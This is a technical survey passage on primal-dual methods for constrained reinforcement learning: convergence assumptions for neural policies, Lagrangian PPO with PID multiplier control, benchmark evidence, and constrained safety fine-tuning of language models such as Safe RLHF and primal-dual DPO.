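Ding and colleagues write that Fisher non-degeneracy holds for Gaussian policies, neural softmax policies and some other neural policies. They cite Fatkhullin and colleagues (2023), a 2022 paper by a different group led by Yuhao Ding, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020). *A Policy Gradient Method for Confounded POMDPs* (2023) cites the same three papers and gives a more specific list: Gaussian policies whose feature map has full row rank, a subclass of policies with neural means, and full-rank exponential families with a parametrized mean.

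The Gaussian case is easy to check. With fixed σ, the Fisher matrix is

F(θ) = E[ ∇_θ μ_θ(s) ∇_θ μ_θ(s)ᵀ ] / σ².

For a Gaussian policy with linear mean θ · φ(s), the Fisher information matrix is the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ divided by σ². If the initial states used in training cover all d feature directions, the matrix's eigenvalues have a positive lower bound that holds for every θ. The noise never vanishes, so the policy cannot become deterministic. A smaller σ increases the eigenvalues but also increases the norm of the score function.

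A simple network that passes the linear mean through a leaky ReLU, with slope 1 on one side of the kink and 0.1 on the other, also qualifies. The gradient of the mean is at least 0.1 times as long as in the linear case, so every eigenvalue is at least 0.01 times as large. The argument about zero outgoing weights doesn't apply, because the network has no trainable hidden layer. In a multilayer mean, the zero gradient gives F(θ) a zero eigenvalue, so any subclass of neural means that qualifies must exclude parameters with zero outgoing weights.

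The claim about neural softmax policies can hold only on a restricted set of parameter values, because it would conflict with Ni and Kamgarpour's result if it covered all of them.

This limits where the theorems apply but doesn't make them wrong. Mondal and Aggarwal allow θ to be any d-dimensional vector and name neural networks as a possible parametrization, but a network with a trainable hidden layer violates their non-degeneracy assumption when θ is unrestricted. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still assumes the relaxed form for every θ in its parameter set and calls it standard.

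### Everywhere or only along the run

The proofs use the Fisher bound only at the parameters reached during training, so a theorem could assume it only there. The milder condition for log-linear policies is already limited in this way. Ni and Kamgarpour require their bound only for feasible parameters, but this helps little when a deterministic policy is feasible. In the two-armed problem, for example, the policy that always plays arm 2 is feasible.

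An assumption that must hold only at the parameters visited during training is more plausible for networks. Random initial weights are almost never exactly zero, and training may stay away from the bad regions. But a user cannot verify the assumption from the architecture beforehand, because it depends on how training goes. Even when it holds, a small positive eigenvalue can make the guarantee useless. In the example with v = 0.1, the formula for PD-ANPG requires about 380,000 more samples per update to halve the bias of the natural gradient, assuming L = 1.

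A user could instead estimate the Fisher matrix before each policy update and stop training if its smallest relevant eigenvalue falls below a chosen limit. This check would not bias the regression at step t, which uses fresh samples drawn after θ^(t) is fixed. But the estimate's error must be smaller than the limit. With score functions of length at most 1 and a limit of 0.001, each check needs on the order of several million state-action pairs. For a large network, the matrix is too big to store, so the user would have to work with matrix-vector products.

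The other option is to drop the non-degeneracy assumption and accept the slower regression rate from the earlier discussion of sampling. This option still requires bounded regression weights and a finite relative condition number.

### Very wide networks

Other theoretical work assumes a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. Ding and colleagues cite two such results for problems without constraints. Wang and colleagues (2019) prove that natural policy gradient methods reach the globally optimal value with overparametrized networks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove the same for a variant of trust-region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy moves in each update.

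The mechanism is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j b_j max(0, u_j · x),

where the input x encodes a state and an action and has length at most 1. The outgoing signs b_j are +1 or −1 and stay fixed. Training changes only the incoming weights u_j, which start at random values of length about 1. An algorithm keeps the total movement of all these weights, measured as one long vector, below R.

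The gradient of f with respect to the weights has length at most 1 for all parameters, because no trainable outgoing weight multiplies it. This keeps the scores bounded. The average unit's weights move by at most R/√m. With R = 10 and a million units, that is 0.01, so few units switch between zero and positive output on a given input. If none switched, f would be exactly linear in the weights, with features fixed at initialization. The kernel of these features, which measures how similar the features of two inputs are, is called the neural tangent kernel.

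We can estimate how wide the network has to be. Let Δ_j be the distance that unit j moves. The unit can switch on an input only if |u_j · x| was at most Δ_j at initialization. Suppose the inputs are spread out, so that this happens for at most a fraction cΔ_j of them. The average number of switched units is then at most c Σ_j Δ_j, which is at most cR√m. Each switched unit changes the output by at most Δ_j/√m compared with the linear model. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared difference is at most R²/m times the number of switched units, so

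mean squared difference from the linear model ≤ cR³ / √m.

Keeping it below a tolerance e² requires m ≥ c²R⁶/e⁴. Halving the typical error e thus takes 16 times as many hidden units.

The output changes by at most R during training, so fitting values of 10 from outputs near zero requires R of about 10. With c = 1, a mean squared difference of 0.01 from the linear model then requires 10¹⁰ hidden units. In the earlier table for γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the transfer error must be 0.000011 to keep its contribution to the gap at 1. Making the difference from the linear model that small as well would require about 8 × 10¹⁵ hidden units. Since these are upper bounds, narrower networks may also behave almost linearly, but the theory does not guarantee it.

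The multiplier can increase the required width further. If reward and utility each need weights of length W, the combined direction w_r + λw_g can have length (1 + λ)W. At the upper limit λ = 20, a single network that fits the combined advantage may need a radius R 21 times as large as without the constraint. The required width then grows by a factor of 21⁶, or about 86 million. Separate networks for the two advantages avoid this factor in the regression, but the policy network still has to follow the combined direction.

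Wide networks still require some assumptions. They have far more parameters than a finite policy table has entries, so the Fisher matrix is singular. The kernel may still keep the matrix's nonzero eigenvalues away from zero if the network doesn't represent any two inputs too similarly and the policy stays random enough. If the network's outputs are the logits and stay between −R and R, an action's probability can still be as low as about e^{−2R}/|A|, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for R = 10 and four actions.

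The main limitation of the wide-network analysis is that it leaves out feature learning. In practice, a robot's network may begin with random responses to camera pixels and gradually learn to recognize doors or obstacles. In the analysis, the hidden units' responses barely change, and training only reweights them. The network can represent complicated functions if its random features are rich enough, but it cannot adapt those features to the task. The theory thus covers neural networks by making them behave like the linear models that earlier theorems handle.

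### Neural actors and critics in constrained problems

A convergence guarantee for a constrained problem can allow a neural network in the policy, the value estimates, or both. NPG-PD and PD-ANPG have no critic, but their policy can be a network if it satisfies the assumptions. Xu and colleagues combine a linear critic with a more general policy, and say their policy assumptions hold for Gaussian policies with linear means and for certain neural parametrizations.

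CRPO, which improves either reward or utility at each step, has a guarantee for a softmax policy with a ReLU network. Ni and Kamgarpour list its sample complexity as 1/ε⁶, for a result that assumes a simulator and bounds the average violation. Mondal and Aggarwal report an additional factor of 1/(1−γ)¹³ for general policies, which is 10¹³ at γ = 0.9. CRPO has no multiplier λ, so its regression never contains a utility advantage multiplied by λ. This makes it easier to keep a wide network close to its initial weights.

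*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) applies a primal-dual neural actor-critic to long-run average rewards. It uses the same kind of policy step as NPG-PD, with a critic supplying the estimates for the regression, and keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2/δ, where δ is the slack. The pseudoinverse defines the step even when the matrix is singular, but it does not bound the step's length. In the two-state example with v = 0.01, the pseudoinverse gives the same vector of length 581.

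Neural critics need a different analysis from neural actors. The critic does not enter the Fisher matrix, so a singular critic does not by itself violate the policy assumptions, but its errors bias the estimated advantages. For linear critics, Xu and colleagues measure this error by finding the best linear fit to each policy's value function and taking the largest mean squared error over all policies. A network can fit better, but finding the best fit is no longer a linear problem, and updates that use the network's own predictions as targets can diverge. Keeping the network close to its initial weights restores the linear analysis but requires the width condition.

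The required width can be very large. The earlier bound on critic bias is Le/((1−γ)√σ_F) for an advantage error of e. With L = 1, σ_F = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, limiting the bound to 1 requires e to be at most about 0.032. If the departure from linearity alone causes an error of that size, the width formula with R = 10 and c = 1 gives about 10¹² hidden units. A utility critic's error is also multiplied by λ, so at λ = 20 the permitted error is 20 times smaller and the required width is 160,000 times larger.

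## Deep implementations and what experiments show

People who train neural policies under constraints rarely run NPG-PD as the theorems describe it. A common alternative adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement learning method. Experiments show the oscillations the theory predicts, but the bounds are far too loose to describe a training run.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes a typical implementation. The constraint is a limit on cost, as is usual in benchmarks. In each iteration, the program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, adjusts the multiplier using the average cost, and then improves the policy on the same batch. The policy is a two-layer network followed by a recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier steps. In one experiment,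 500 updates took 7 million environment steps, or about 14 episodes of 1,000 steps per update.

### Where the implementation departs from the proof

The table compares Lagrangian PPO with sample-based NPG-PD. "None" means that none of the theorems discussed so far covers the change.

| Change | What it breaks in the proof | Theorems that help |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped objective | The step is no longer a least-squares fit to the advantage | None |
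| Adam optimizer | Noise in the steps no longer cancels exactly on average | None |
| Several passes over each batch | The data no longer come from the current policy | Tian and colleagues, for linear values and with restarts |
| Bootstrapped advantages | The advantage estimates are biased | Xu and colleagues, for linear critics and with an error floor |
| Objective divided by 1 + λ | The KL terms no longer telescope with equal weights | None, but the proof is easy to adapt |
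| Discounted costs for the policy, undiscounted costs for the multiplier | The terms containing λ no longer cancel | None |
| No upper limit on λ | The utility error and the curvature term have no fixed bound | PMD-PD for tables; the 2020 analysis of NPG-PD, with a slower rate for the violation |
| Deployment of the last policy | The bound covers only the average | RPG-PD and related methods, under strict limits on the approximation error |

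Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a clipping range of 0.2, PPO's objective stops rising once an action with a positive advantage reaches 1.2 times its old probability, or once an action with a negative advantage falls to 0.8 times its old probability. The change in log-probability is then no longer proportional to the advantage.

Suppose p = 0.5 on the two arms, and the objective clips reward and cost separately, as Stooke and colleagues do. Maximizing it moves p to 0.6 for every multiplier strictly between 0 and 1, and to 0.4 for every multiplier above 1, whereas a natural gradient step shrinks to zero as the multiplier approaches 1. PPO takes only a limited number of gradient steps per batch, which makes the jump from 0.6 to 0.4 less abrupt.

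Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This rescaling treats parameters separately, whereas the Fisher matrix also accounts for how they interact. The division is also nonlinear, so the average of many noisy Adam steps can differ from the step for the average gradient, and PD-ANPG's proof relies on the two agreeing.

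The smoothness bound in the proof of Ding and colleagues holds for any parameter update, so it still applies after all of these changes to the policy step. One can then define w as the direction the optimizer took. The error err measures how poorly this direction fits the advantage on the optimal policy's states, and it includes the combined effect of clipping, Adam and reused data. But the theorem could bound err only because w was nearly a least-squares fit, and the proof does not guarantee that err is small for other directions.

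Dividing the objective by 1 + λ is easier to handle. Stooke and colleagues do this because a large multiplier can otherwise change the parameters so much that learning becomes unstable. The policy's step size becomes η₁/(1 + λ^(t)), so the KL terms telescope only if one weights the inequality for step t by 1/(1 + λ^(t)). If the multiplier's step shrinks by the same factor, the rest of the proof holds for a weighted average of the policies, in which a policy trained at λ = 9 counts a tenth as much as one trained at λ = 0.

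The division can even tighten the curvature term in the bound. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, λ can reach 20, so the combined direction w_r + λw_g can be 21 times as long as either fit, and the curvature term in the original proof grows by a factor of up to 441. In the weighted version, that term grows by a factor of at most 21, but the terms for the starting policy and multiplier also grow by a factor of up to 21.

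The mismatch in discounting is harder to fix. Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier with the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, while PPO normally discounts future costs when it updates the policy, so the two updates optimize different Lagrangians. At γ = 0.99, a cost incurred 500 steps after the action that caused it has full weight in the multiplier update but only 0.7% of that weight in the policy update.

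Some practical choices bring the implementation closer to the theory. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost, much as NPG-PD fits w_r and w_g separately. If a single critic estimated the combined reward, raising λ by 1 would immediately shift the correct value by 5 in a state with a cost value of 5, and the critic would be wrong by that amount. They also estimate the violation from observed episodes, so errors in the cost critic do not directly bias the multiplier update.

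### Experiments in the theory papers

Ding and colleagues tested sample-based NPG-PD on six simulated robots (an ant, a humanoid, a half-cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a swimmer) with a speed limit of 25. They compared it with Lagrangian versions of PPO and trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), and with CUP and FOCOPS. NPG-PD earned the highest reward on the ant, humanoid and half-cheetah, with similar constraint values. It tied with Lagrangian PPO on the walker and was competitive with CUP and FOCOPS on the swimmer. On the hopper, it earned more reward than CUP and FOCOPS, although early oscillations slowed its learning.

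The learning curves show 95% bootstrap intervals from three random seeds. Resampling three runs cannot produce a mean outside their range, so if the variation between runs is symmetric, such an interval contains the true mean only about 75% of the time. Small differences between the curves are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. TRPO also follows the natural gradient direction, so NPG-PD's advantage over Lagrangian TRPO must come at least partly from something else, such as the step sizes.

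The theorem does not cover these tasks because the robots' actions are continuous and its bound contains the logarithm of the number of actions. Policies for such robots are usually Gaussian, with a mean computed by a neural network. If the network has a trainable hidden layer, Fisher non-degeneracy also fails. The experiment is evidence that the algorithm works in practice, but it does not test the theorem.

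The random constrained MDP of Bai and colleagues is much closer to the theory. With 10 states and 5 actions, the Fisher matrix has rank at most 40, so their 35 features can give a non-singular matrix as long as the policy doesn't become nearly deterministic.

The experiment did not use the theorem's step sizes. For 7,000 updates, the theorem sets the multiplier's step to 1/√7,000, or about 0.012, but the experiment used 0.1. Bai and colleagues drew the utilities uniformly between −0.71 and 0.29 and required a value of at least 0. In a typical draw, always choosing the action with the highest utility gives a value of about 0.6, so tightening the constraint by 0.5 used up most of the slack. By the earlier bound, this could lower the reward value by about 4 on a scale that ends at 5, but the experiment showed no such loss.

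### Oscillation and PID control

Stooke and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on oscillation. They tested the plain multiplier update in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. In most of the environments, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. For a four-legged robot called Doggo, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as expected when the multiplier adds up past violations.

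Increasing the multiplier's step size, K_I, made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared. The two-armed problem behaves similarly. Making the multiplier's step size ten times the policy's narrows the swings from 0.10–0.90 to about 0.35–0.65 and shortens the cycle to less than a third of its length.

In the robot experiments, a large multiplier step (K_I = 0.1) made the multiplier jump between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. The convergence bound also gets worse as the multiplier's step grows, but it does not identify the best value.

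To damp the oscillations without such large steps, Stooke and colleagues borrowed PID control from engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Let Δ be the cost minus its limit, and let I be the running sum of Δ, kept nonnegative. The multiplier becomes

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, increase in cost since the last update) ).

The ordinary method has only the integral term K_I I. The proportional term reacts to a violation immediately, and the derivative term reacts while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

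Their argument extends a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats gradient steps on a Lagrangian as the motion of an oscillator. The curvature of the objective and the constraint provides the damping. In a constrained MDP written in occupancy measures, the objective and the constraint are both linear, so they have no curvature to provide damping. The proportional term supplies damping along the direction in which the constraint value changes.

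Its effect can be calculated on the two arms. With a policy step of 0.1, K_I = 0.1 and this order of updates, small loops keep their size when K_P = 0. When K_P = 1, each loop is about a fifth the size of the previous one, and the distance to the solution falls tenfold in about 180 steps. RPG-PD needed about 610 steps at τ = 0.05 and converged to a slightly wrong policy. PID control leaves the solution unchanged, because the integral term stops changing only when the violation is zero.

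For Doggo with a cost limit of 50, adding the proportional term removed most oscillations for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Users can therefore choose K_I from a range of three orders of magnitude. In all four environments tested this way, the proportional term reduced total violation during training for K_I below 0.1. Stooke and colleagues averaged the results for each setting over four runs and tuned the controllers by hand.

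The same controller settings also behave quite differently at different reward scales, because multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies λ* by 10 while leaving the optimal policy unchanged. The theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, which avoids this problem. Stooke and colleagues instead multiplied the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. At a constrained optimum where the two weighted gradients cancel, this ratio equals λ*, so the rescaled multiplier should settle at 1. In their test, the learning curves were nearly identical for reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10.

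Later evidence for PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian TRPO, even after considerable tuning. None of the Lagrangian methods converged on the paper's Reacher task, which uses a robot arm. These tests used TRPO, while Stooke and colleagues used PPO, so the benefit may depend on the policy update method.

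Papers from 2026 still treat the multiplier as a weak point. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its exact minimizer over λ therefore jumps from zero to the maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even with a perfect cost estimate. Moderate gradient steps avoid this jump, but very large ones nearly reproduce it. A quadratic penalty makes the response continuous but keeps the multiplier at zero until a violation occurs. RPG-PD's quadratic term has a similar drawback.

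*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that methods that learn from stored data often oscillate. Its own method, which adds a quadratic penalty for violations, met the cost limits on every task tested. The paper takes this as a sign of convergence to a saddle point, but an overly cautious policy would also meet the limits.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that ordinary and PID multipliers can be written as special cases of it. Its tests used only simulated environments. All three papers compare their own proposals with older methods, so their results are weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

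### Benchmark comparisons

Lagrangian methods have done well against more complicated ones. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym by Ray and colleagues, in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat constrained policy optimization (CPO). CPO is designed to keep every update close to the feasible set and requires a time-consuming line search. In *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more types of robot, Lagrangian methods also ranked first for safety, but they had difficulty earning reward with robot arms. CPO-based methods earned about as much reward as unconstrained ones but were less safe than Lagrangian methods, particularly on high-dimensional tasks.

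Average cost can hide episodes with much higher costs. On a task where a simulated car must reach a goal, *Saute RL* reports a mean cost of 16.65 during training with Lagrangian TRPO, compared with 19.88 without any constraint. However, one in ten episodes with Lagrangian TRPO had a cost of at least 51. PID control lowered the mean to 13.72, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 for the ordinary Lagrangian method.

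The spread also makes the multiplier update noisy. A distribution with a mean of 16.65 and a tenth of its episodes at 51 or more has a standard deviation of at least 11, so an average over 14 such episodes has a standard error of at least 3. If the true mean is 2 below the limit, the estimate will often be above the limit, which moves the multiplier in the wrong direction.

### How noisy the gradients are

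The gradient estimates are also noisy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that the estimates used in deep policy gradient methods correlate poorly with the true gradient, that learned critics fail to fit the true value function, and that the objective the methods optimize does not match the true reward landscape. According to a summary of this work in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the estimates get worse as training proceeds and on harder tasks. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the observed return reduces the noise only slightly.

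*Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) approximated the true gradient with 10 million samples at each checkpoint and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the gradients used in training matched its direction. The policy's gradients were much less accurate than the critic's. But more accurate gradients did not always lead to better learning, and on Reacher the better-performing configurations had less accurate gradients.

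The proof for PD-ANPG makes this less surprising, because independent noise largely cancels over many small steps. Suppose each gradient estimate has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the true gradient. If the errors are independent and the true gradient barely changes, the sum of 100 estimates has a similarity of about 0.7. A critic's bias does not cancel in this way, so the critics' poor fit may matter more for the theory than the low similarity of individual gradient estimates.

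All these measurements come from tasks without constraints. A constraint should make the problem worse near the solution, where the reward and utility gradients nearly cancel but their noise does not. If each sampled advantage on the two arms with p = 0.5 has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, reducing the gradient's standard error to the size of the gradient takes four samples at λ = 0 and about 720 at λ = 0.9. A useful experiment would measure gradient quality on a constrained task, separately for each value of the multiplier.

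### Behaviour, numbers and certificates

The evidence supports the theory well as a description of qualitative behaviour. The theory explains why cost and multiplier oscillate, why the multiplier lags behind, why larger multiplier steps make the cycles shorter and smaller, and why a proportional term helps. These predictions depend on the basic interaction between policy and multiplier, which clipping and Adam change but do not remove. The theory does less well at predicting how a particular network will learn, since benchmark results vary considerably between robots.

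The theory does not give usable numerical bounds. Some of the runs that Stooke and colleagues report last 40 million steps, or about 2,900 updates. For that many updates, even the tabular theorem with exact gradients bounds the average gap only by 1,300 at γ = 0.99, where the maximum value is 100. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 13 and the maximum value is 10. The theorem for general smooth policies is far looser. At γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, its optimization term alone stays above 100 for at least 10¹⁶ updates.

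Theorems designed for neural networks do not help here. Bai and colleagues note that the guarantee for CRPO, which uses no multiplier, requires a network width of order T⁴, where T is the number of updates. Ignoring constants, 2,900 updates would require about 7 × 10¹³ hidden units.

The theory cannot certify a trained policy, because the transfer error is unknown, ordinary networks violate the Fisher assumption, and the bound usually applies to an average of policies rather than the one deployed. Testing the final policy works better. If an episode's discounted utility lies between 0 and 10, about 15,000 independent test episodes give a 95% lower confidence bound only 0.1 below the measured average. Choosing the best of 100 saved policies with the same tests raises the requirement to about 38,000 episodes per policy.

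Such a test certifies only the expected utility in the environment that generated the episodes. It does not measure how much reward a better policy could have earned. An upper bound on the optimal reward would require computing the dual function, which means solving a reinforcement learning problem to global optimality.

### Theory as a guide to design

Defenders of the theory can reply that it is meant to lead to better algorithms and that nobody should expect realistic constants from a worst-case proof. Several cases support this reply. Stooke and colleagues derived the proportional term from an analysis of damping before testing it on robots. Tightening the threshold also came from a convergence argument, and it removed the average violation in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Regularized and optimistic updates, which theorists developed to obtain last-iterate guarantees, stopped the oscillations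 in small experiments.

Practice has also influenced theory. The tabular method PMD-PD, published a year after the PID paper, adds the same kind of proportional term to the policy's weight on utility and has a faster proven convergence rate than NPG-PD. Ding and colleagues cite the PID paper when they list oscillation as a problem for future work.

Comparing convergence bounds is a poor way to choose an algorithm. In the experiments described earlier, RPG-PD did better than NPG-PD, and the augmented Lagrangian method did better than log-linear RPG-PD, although the weaker performer had the better bound in both cases. How the update damps oscillation was a better guide to performance than the exponent in the theorem.

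## Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Researchers also use primal-dual methods to make language models helpful while limiting harmful output. The model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the complete response is a single action. An episode usually lasts one step, so γ = 0 and the factors of 1/(1−γ) in the earlier bounds disappear. A penalty for moving away from the original model gives the problem a closed-form solution. But that solution is a distribution over all possible responses, and most of the proofs apply to it rather than to the network trained to approximate it.

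### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The reward model is usually trained under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used these data to train a cost model to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this. They instead limited the average cost, with an adjustable offset that makes the limit stricter,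 and trained the language model with alternating primal-dual updates.

Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B over three rounds of data collection and training, adding prompts from deliberate attacks on the model from the second round on. Human evaluators rated the trained model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The method has no convergence guarantee.

### The optimum over all responses

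Let g(x, y) be a safety score, such as the negative of the cost. The constrained problem is to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))], subject to E[g(x, y)] ≥ b.

The reference model π_ref is the language model before this stage of training, and β > 0 is the penalty weight. Unlike the entropy bonuses in the last-iterate methods, which distorted the original problem, this penalty is part of the original problem, so there is no bias to remove.

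For a fixed multiplier λ, define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) + λ g(x, y))/β ) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r + λg and inserting the result into the Lagrangian gives

L(π, λ) = β E[log Z_λ(x)] − λb − β E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_λ(· | x))].

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π_λ. So π_λ is the best response distribution for this multiplier, and the dual function is

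D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( (r(x, y) + λ g(x, y))/β ) ] ] − λb.

Its first two derivatives are

D′(λ) = E_{π_λ}[g] − b and D″(λ) = E_x[ Var_{π_λ}(g) ] / β.

A variance is never negative, so D is convex, and it has no kinks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, prove that gradient descent on λ converges geometrically once it is near λ*, provided that safety scores still vary between responses to the same prompt. If scores never exceed G in absolute value, D″ is at most G²/β. (The printed bound, G/β, is too small when G is above 1.)

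The expectation inside D is over the reference model's responses, so one can sample and score responses once, then reweight the stored scores for any λ, β or b. This makes it possible to find the multiplier without training the language model.

### Two responses

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use an example that amounts to the two-armed problem with threshold 0.7 and a KL penalty. Response 1, the first arm, is helpful but unsafe, and response 2 is safe but unhelpful. The reference model gives response 1 with probability 0.3, and β = 0.05. The closed form is then

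p = 0.3 e^{20(1−λ)} / ( 0.3 e^{20(1−λ)} + 0.7 ),

where p is the probability of response 1. At λ = 0, p is almost exactly 1. At λ = 1 it is 0.3, the most the constraint allows, so λ* = 1. A multiplier of 0.9 already gives p = 0.76. Gradient descent on D with a step size of 0.2 takes nine steps to bring λ from 0 to within 0.001 of 1.

Li and colleagues instead update the policy and multiplier together, with effective step sizes of 0.6. The plain method diverged, while their optimistic method converged. Near the solution, simultaneous plain updates with a step size of 0.6 increase the distance to it by about 2% per step. They converge for any step size below about 0.24 because the KL penalty damps the oscillation, but at 0.1 they take about 1,600 steps to reduce the distance tenfold. If the multiplier update uses the new policy instead of the old one, the plain method converges locally even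 at 0.6. It then takes about 150 steps to reduce the distance tenfold, compared with about 39 for the optimistic method. Optimism therefore speeds up convergence in this example but is not necessary for it.

### From the distribution to the network

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Nobody can store π_λ as a table, so a network has to approximate it. The formula for the Lagrangian shows what this costs. If D_θ is the dual function for the network's policies, then

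D_θ(λ) = D(λ) − β · min_θ E[KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_λ(· | x))].

The parametrization gap is therefore at most β times the smallest achievable divergence, taken at the multiplier that minimizes D_θ.

Expected safety can be more sensitive. If safety scores lie between −G and G, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of k can shift expected safety by at most G√(2k). Divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.0001 per token becomes 0.01 over 100 tokens. With scores between −10 and 10, that allows a shift of up to about 1.4.

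Huang and colleagues train the network only once, after finding λ*. They use r + λ*g to generate artificial preferences and fit the network with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The convergence theorem covers only the multiplier. The network reaches π_λ* if it can represent every policy, the dataset is large enough and training finds the optimum.

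In the main experiment, they sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. For required safety improvements from −1.4 to 5.4 points, the dual calculation predicted the trained models' improvements well, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. About 600 prompts were enough to stabilize the multiplier, but when the required improvement was large, using fewer than 100 responses per prompt made the estimated multiplier too large. One likely reason is that reweighting cannot raise the average safety above that of the safest sampled response.

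Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that such one-shot methods do not find the optimal network parameters. Their method repeatedly trains the network for the current multiplier and then updates the multiplier. They prove that dual methods can find an optimal constrained policy up to the parametrization gap, and test the approach on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Li and colleagues point out that the training problem for each multiplier is nonconvex and that the method solves it only approximately. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a model to turn questions into database queries, has a bound like that of Paternain and colleagues. If some parameter setting is strictly feasible, the duality gap depends mainly on how closely the network can match every policy.

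### An optimistic multiplier in practice

Li and colleagues prove that, for response distributions, the final policy and multiplier converge geometrically. They assume that a Slater policy exists, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. The convergence is to the optimum under the learned scores, so the theorem has no term for errors in those scores.

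For networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The proof also assumes a Slater policy within the class, log-probabilities that change at a bounded rate with the parameters, and updates that stay close to the exact natural gradient step. The size of the neighbourhood depends on p_min, which cannot exceed 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ for the responses above. The assumption about updates covers sampling and numerical error, which larger batches reduce. However, a network too small to follow the ideal policy can still satisfy this assumption if its gradients are exact, so the assumption does not replace a bound on the transfer error.

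Their experiment, also with Alpaca-7B, uses PPO-style updates for the policy and applies optimism only to the multiplier. In each update, the change in log λ is proportional to

2v_t − v_{t−1},

where v_t is the latest constraint violation. Summed over time, the extra part v_t − v_{t−1} leaves the current violation, so this is an integral term plus a proportional term of equal weight. In other words, it is a version of the PID control that Stooke and colleagues tested on robots. Li and colleagues set the multiplier's step size to 0.5, deliberately large enough to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the plain version became less safe. This is evidence that the extra term makes large steps safer, but a carefully tuned plain method might do just as well.

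### Learning directly from preferences

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a guarantee that includes the error from learning scores. Du, Kong and Srikant first train a model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons. By the closed form, the difference in reward between two responses equals β times the difference in log(π/π_ref), so this model supplies the reward information. For each multiplier, they then fit a second model to the harmlessness comparisons. This takes two trained models instead of the three in Safe RLHF.

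After K rounds, Du and colleagues' bounds on the reward gap and the constraint violation contain a term of order 1/√K and terms for estimation error. The bounds apply to a policy drawn at random from the K rounds. They assume that an upper bound on the optimal multiplier is known and that every fitting problem is solved exactly. Du and colleagues also treat each prompt-response pair as a separate entry in a table and leave parametrized policies to future work.

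This table makes the bound vacuous for language models. For any pair missing from the preference data, the estimation term is at least as large as the maximum possible score, whatever the regularization, and a deployed model mostly writes responses that no annotator has compared. Du and colleagues also analyse a version with exploration bonuses that removes the dependence on the original data, but it needs more new data as the number of possible pairs grows.

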